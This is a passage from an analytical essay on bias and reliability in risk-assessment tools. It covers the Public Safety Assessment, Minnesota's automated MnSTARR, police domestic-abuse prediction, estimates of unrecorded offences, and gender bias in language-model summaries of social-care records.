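| Missed hearing longer ago | Missed hearing | The court that recorded it |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | New arrest | The sentencing judge |

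Software adds up the points and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence. No item covers attitude, friends or remorse, so a sullen defendant gets the same scores as a charming one with the same record.

Someone still has to interpret the record. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that automation "will not ensure that court or criminal history data are interpreted correctly". Each area has to apply the developers' definition of violent offences to state law to make its own list, and assessors take a five-to-six-hour course. The guide also recommends that an independent reviewer rescore randomly chosen cases. This check works much better here than it would for the LSI-R, because the score doesn't depend on an interview and the reviewer sees the same evidence as the assessor.

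The reviewer can't tell whether the earlier decisions in the record were fair. Suppose a man shoves a guard while running out of a shop with a coat. One officer might book him for theft and another for robbery, and only the robbery is likely to count as a violent offence. The PSA uses the charge before any court has examined it. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) studied booking charges that ended in dismissal or acquittal. These charges raised the recommended level of supervision in about 27% of cases, according to HRDAG (2020), the human rights data group where two of the three researchers worked.

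HRDAG goes too far in describing such charges as not sufficiently supported by the facts, since prosecutors also drop well-founded charges, for example when a witness refuses to testify. The 27% shows that an officer's choice of charge matters a great deal, but because it covers all defendants together, it doesn't show whether officers choose differently for different groups.

Tests of the finished scores have been fairly favourable. *Testing predictive biases at the intersection of race-ethnicity and sex* found that the PSA predicted all three outcomes consistently for white, Black and Hispanic men and women at several sites. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* examined 22,387 felony cases from one New Mexico county. It found similar accuracy across racial groups for missed hearings and new arrests, but the violence flag performed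 poorly for Black defendants.

By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts used the tool. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two of those districts. About 90% of defendants in the lowest risk category for missing hearings came to court, compared with 48.5% in the highest, so the scores do help predict attendance. But the researchers could not compare racial groups, because the records lacked race or ethnicity for 64.6% of the sample. A court that no longer interviews defendants depends on its clerks to record the data needed to check whether its scores are fair.

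These tests also compare one set of records with another, so uneven policing can make biased scores look accurate. A missed hearing counts as an outcome only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so a judge who phones one absent defendant and issues a warrant for another affects which absences the test counts.

### A prison tool with and without caseworkers

Taking people out of the scoring can also improve predictions. In 2013 Minnesota's prison caseworkers began filling in a recidivism risk tool called MnSTARR by hand. *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability, Predictive Validity, and Return* (Duwe and Rocque, 2017) compared the caseworkers' scores for people released in 2014 with scores that a computer produced from the state's databases. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. Duwe and Rocque call this inter-rater reliability,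 but the figures measure how closely caseworkers matched the computer, and two caseworkers might have matched each other more or less closely.

Agreement of 0.81 or more is excellent by the usual standards, yet the computer's scores still predicted reoffending significantly better. Duwe and Rocque split the men's assessments into five groups to see the effect of lower agreement. Where the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74, the caseworkers' AUC was 0.05 lower than the computer's, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance. Minnesota releases about 8,000 prisoners a year, and Duwe and Rocque estimate that agreement at that level would cause more than 1,000 additional wrong predictions.

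The lower accuracy of the caseworkers' scores is good evidence that most of their departures from the database were mistakes, since corrections should have improved the predictions. Some departures may still have been corrections. The lower accuracy isn't evidence of prejudice, because random slips reduce accuracy too. Duwe worked for the prison department, which had developed the tool and was about to automate it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

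Minnesota fully automated the tool in November 2016. Duwe and Rocque estimated that each dollar spent on automation would return nearly $22 within five years, mainly by saving staff time. They recommended similar changes to interview-based tools like the LSI-R. An agency could check whether a prisoner had received visits instead of asking an assessor whether he was a "social isolate". It could look up whether staff had identified him as an active gang member instead of asking how many of his friends had criminal records.

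Everyone who looks up a prisoner's records will get the same answers, but the items based on records do not measure quite the same things as the interview questions they replace. A prisoner whose family cannot afford the journey gets no visits, however close they are. The gang item still depends on the judgement of whichever official put the prisoner on the gang list, perhaps years ago, and nobody who calculates the score will know the reason for that decision.

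The current version, MnSTARR 3.0, will help to decide who can get early release. Its violence score for men includes active membership of a "security threat group", which the prison had recorded for 27% of the men in a recent test sample. It also includes serious and frequent misconduct, and misconduct enters the record only if staff report it.

Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025) tested the tool on 30,141 people released between 2017 and 2021. The AUCs for its four scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.80, which is very good for this field. Among men with no new felony conviction within three years, the tool wrongly flagged 39% of Black men and 36% of white men.

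The consultants describe racial disparity as minimal, which is reasonable for the felony score but generous for the violence score. At the cut-off where men enter the top risk category, reconviction rates for violence differed by nearly 15 percentage points between Black and Asian people with the same score. Only about 2% of the sample was Asian, so that estimate is imprecise. Neither result shows whether staff are quicker to put Black prisoners on the gang list, because the analysis uses the list without examining how staff compiled it.

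### Predicting domestic abuse without the victim's answers

British police forces hold a lot of information about people who have called them before. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, tested how much the DASH questionnaire adds to this information. They began with about 350,000 incidents that a large urban force attended between 2011 and 2016, and selected one incident for each pair of people. That left about 60,000 current or former couples and 24,000 other pairs, such as a parent and a teenage son.

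The best model was a logistic regression that dropped weak predictors. It could use both people's criminal and abuse histories, their ages, details of the incident, and neighbourhood statistics such as deprivation. It predicted whether the victim would suffer serious violence or a sexual offence in a further incident within a year. The police recorded such an incident for 3.6% of victims of partner abuse. The table shows the model's results for all victims of partner abuse.

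| Method | AUC | Share of later victims it flagged | Share of flagged people who became later victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with DASH answers | 0.748 | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Model without DASH answers | 0.748 | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| Officers' risk grades | 0.567 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Leaving out the victims' answers and the officers' grades made almost no difference. Turner and colleagues probably exaggerate when they say that the model found 5.2 times as many later victims as the officers did. They meant the model to flag the same share of cases as the officers, about 4.2%, but their published error rates for the officers imply a share of only about 2%. If the officers' published detection rate is too low in the same proportion, the model found between two and three times as many later victims as they did. The comparison of AUCs doesn't have this problem and also strongly favours the model. Even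 so, the model missed four out of five later victims.

Asking victims can still be useful despite this result. Two DASH answers were among the strongest predictors in the full model, one about a pregnancy or recent baby and the other about conflict over contact with children. In the English force that Myhill and colleagues studied, the answers to these questions were among those that depended least on the officer. Turner and colleagues also report that in similar work on Spanish data, the police questionnaire predicted much better than DASH, and pregnancy was the most useful item. They suspect that DASH does worse because of how British officers question victims, often in a hurry and without gaining their trust.

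The model identified future victims better than the officers did in every ethnic group and at every level of deprivation. But the fairness test relied on officers' perceptions of the victim's ethnicity, which they had recorded in only two thirds of cases. Serious harm followed in 2.2% of partner cases where they had left it blank, compared with 4.4% where they had recorded the victim as European. Turner and colleagues suspect that officers skipped the question when a case seemed minor. If so, the victims the researchers could include depended partly on how serious each case first seemed to an officer.

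Officers graded 5.6% of Asian victims of partner abuse as high risk, compared with 4.3% of European victims, although recorded serious harm was less common among the Asian victims, at 3.5%. Officers may have overestimated the danger to Asian victims, or Asian victims may have been less likely to call the police a second time. A model trained on these records would correct the officers' mistake in the first case, but in the second it could underestimate the risk to people in real danger. The model did not use ethnicity directly, but neighbourhood and police history can partly indicate it.

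Economists at the London School of Economics have made similar proposals. A September 2025 policy brief from CEP, a research centre there, reports that machine-learning models based on criminal history could identify up to 1,234 of the 1,702 repeat attacks that officers' DASH grades had missed. The brief does not give the number of false alarms, which matters because any model can catch more attacks by flagging more people.

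CEP proposes a two-step process. A model would first screen each case using criminal history while the call was still being handled, and a more sensitive instrument would then separate the true high-risk cases from the false alarms. The first step would make grading somewhat more consistent, which matters because the police inspectorate found that some forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk and others more than 80%. But if the second step only removes false alarms, it can't help a woman the first step missed. Officers would also need to be able to use her answers to raise her risk level.

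### Offences that the police never recorded

The strongest objection to scoring people from records is that the police observe some groups' offences more often than others'. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this affects four risk scores in current use: the PSA's scores for new arrests and violent arrests, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and a British scale of reconviction risk (OGRS3).

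Researchers calculated four risk scores for each of 10,000 people in court records from Harris County, Texas. They then matched Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The matched people's scores differed little, as one would expect, because the tools rely mainly on arrests and age.

The next step was to estimate how many offences lay behind those arrests:

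crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

Suppose police make 100 arrests for drug use in each of two groups, but 2% of offences lead to an arrest in the first group and 4% in the second. The first group has committed 5,000 offences and the second 2,500, although both have the same number of arrests. Zilka and colleagues took the real arrest rates from two national surveys, one in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving, and another in which victims report assaults, robberies, thefts and sexual offences.

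Some of these crimes were the work of people who had never been arrested, so the researchers calculated:

unrecorded crimes = λ × crimes − arrests

Here λ is the share of a group's crimes that the researchers assigned to people with an arrest record. A computer distributed the unrecorded crimes at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same type of offence. The researchers then matched Black and white people again, now on their total crimes, recorded and estimated. The table shows how much higher Black people scored than the matched white people, as a percentage of each scale's range.

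| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The 7.1% gap between Black defendants and white defendants who had committed similar crimes is about 0.36 of a level on the PSA's six-level scale for new arrests. The average gap would be the same if a little over a third of Black defendants scored one level higher than those white defendants and the rest scored the same.

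The method more or less guarantees the direction of this result. If police arrest Black people for a larger share of their offences, Black people with the same number of offences must have more arrests, and these tools add points for arrests or for the convictions that follow. The study's main contribution is its estimate of the size of the gap, which depends on assumptions. The main figures set λ at 1, as if people with an arrest record had committed all of their group's crimes, which can't be right. Estimating λ from data made the gaps only slightly smaller, and they persisted when the researchers varied their other assumptions.

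National arrest rates may also be wrong for one Texas county. When the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gaps roughly doubled. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but the victim survey had too few of them to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for white people instead.

Input bias in these tools thus arises through policing, well before anyone fills in a form. Uneven policing also causes label bias, which is a separate problem. The gap between Black and white scores was smaller for violent arrests than for new arrests of any kind, probably because arrest rates for drug offences and drink-driving are especially unequal. For this reason, Turner and colleagues considered counting only serious charges in their model, but that would have made it less accurate because few abusers have such charges.

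Missing records have a different effect when the person scored is a victim. According to a survey that Turner and colleagues cite, 79% of victims do not report domestic abuse to the police. The strongest predictor in their model was the time since the abuser's last recorded incident. Two women may each have been attacked five times by their partners, but one called the police every time and the other is calling for the first time. The database contains four earlier attacks on the first woman and none on the second, so the model will probably rate the second as safer. An officer could learn about the earlier attacks on the second woman by asking her.

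The outcome in that study was also limited to physical and sexual violence. Police records contain little about controlling behaviour, partly because officers often fail to recognise it. A model built on those records can't make up for this, and if forces stopped asking about control, they would never collect the data to build a better one.

The case for relying on records is stronger for some facts than for others. A computer can look up a partner's convictions, so an officer adds little by asking a frightened woman about them. The officer's time would be better spent asking about threats, fear and control, which no database holds unless somebody asks. Turner and colleagues also want predictions to supplement officers' judgement, and warn that police forces short of money will be tempted to use them as a replacement.

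### Software that writes the notes

More than half of the local authorities in England use large language models in social work, according to Lepone (2025). These tools can save time by generating and summarising case notes. They also take over part of the assessor's job, because a summary has to leave things out and its reader may never open the full record.

In *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether this software treats men and women alike. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were both from 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person.

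*Gender bias in large language models (LLMs) in adult social care* (Rickman, 2024) found no sign of bias in Llama 3, but found that Gemma's summaries played down women's physical and mental health needs. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often to describe men. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives an example in which a summary said an 84-year-old man had a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes described a woman, the summary suggested that she was "independent" despite her limitations.

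This evidence is unusually clean because the two records in each pair differed only in gender. Researchers studying human assessors have rarely been able to rule out real differences between the cases. Rickman concludes that women could receive less care, since councils allocate it by perceived need. That is plausible, but the study compared the wording of summaries, not decisions about care. A social worker who knows the woman may well notice what the summary leaves out, but a manager who approves budgets from summaries probably won't.

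The result is also specific to particular models. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, and Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* notes that it is unclear which models councils use. A newer model could be better or worse, so councils would need to repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model. The test is cheap compared with sending actors to interviews with hundreds of officials.

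If every social worker in a council used the same biased model, their summaries would differ less, because the same software would write them all. An officer-effect study like the one on DASH forms would then find smaller differences between social workers, even if women's needs were missing from every summary. A woman would also lose the chance that a more careful note-taker might record her needs. But a council can correct one faulty model much faster than it can change the habits of several hundred employees.

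The gender swap detects only the bias that the software adds. If a social worker had written less about a woman's pain than about a man's, both versions of her record would lack the same details. Lighthouse Reports' test of Rotterdam's fraud model had the same limitation.

Transcription software could help with this problem by preserving the interviewee's own words. The woman who told a British officer that she did what her partner wanted "to keep the peace" would have had those words on file, whichever box the officer ticked. A supervisor could then compare the form with the transcript. But the officer would still choose the questions, so the transcript could lack important information that the officer didn't ask for.

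A language model could fill in the risk items itself. Given a full transcript, it might apply the definition of control more consistently than a tired officer. If it had only the officer's notes, it could use only what the officer had chosen to write down. An agency could test such a system by swapping the sex in several hundred files and counting how many of its answers change. Swapping ethnicity would be harder, because names, languages and places of birth would all have to change together. To find out what the notes left out, someone would have to compare them with recordings of the interviews.
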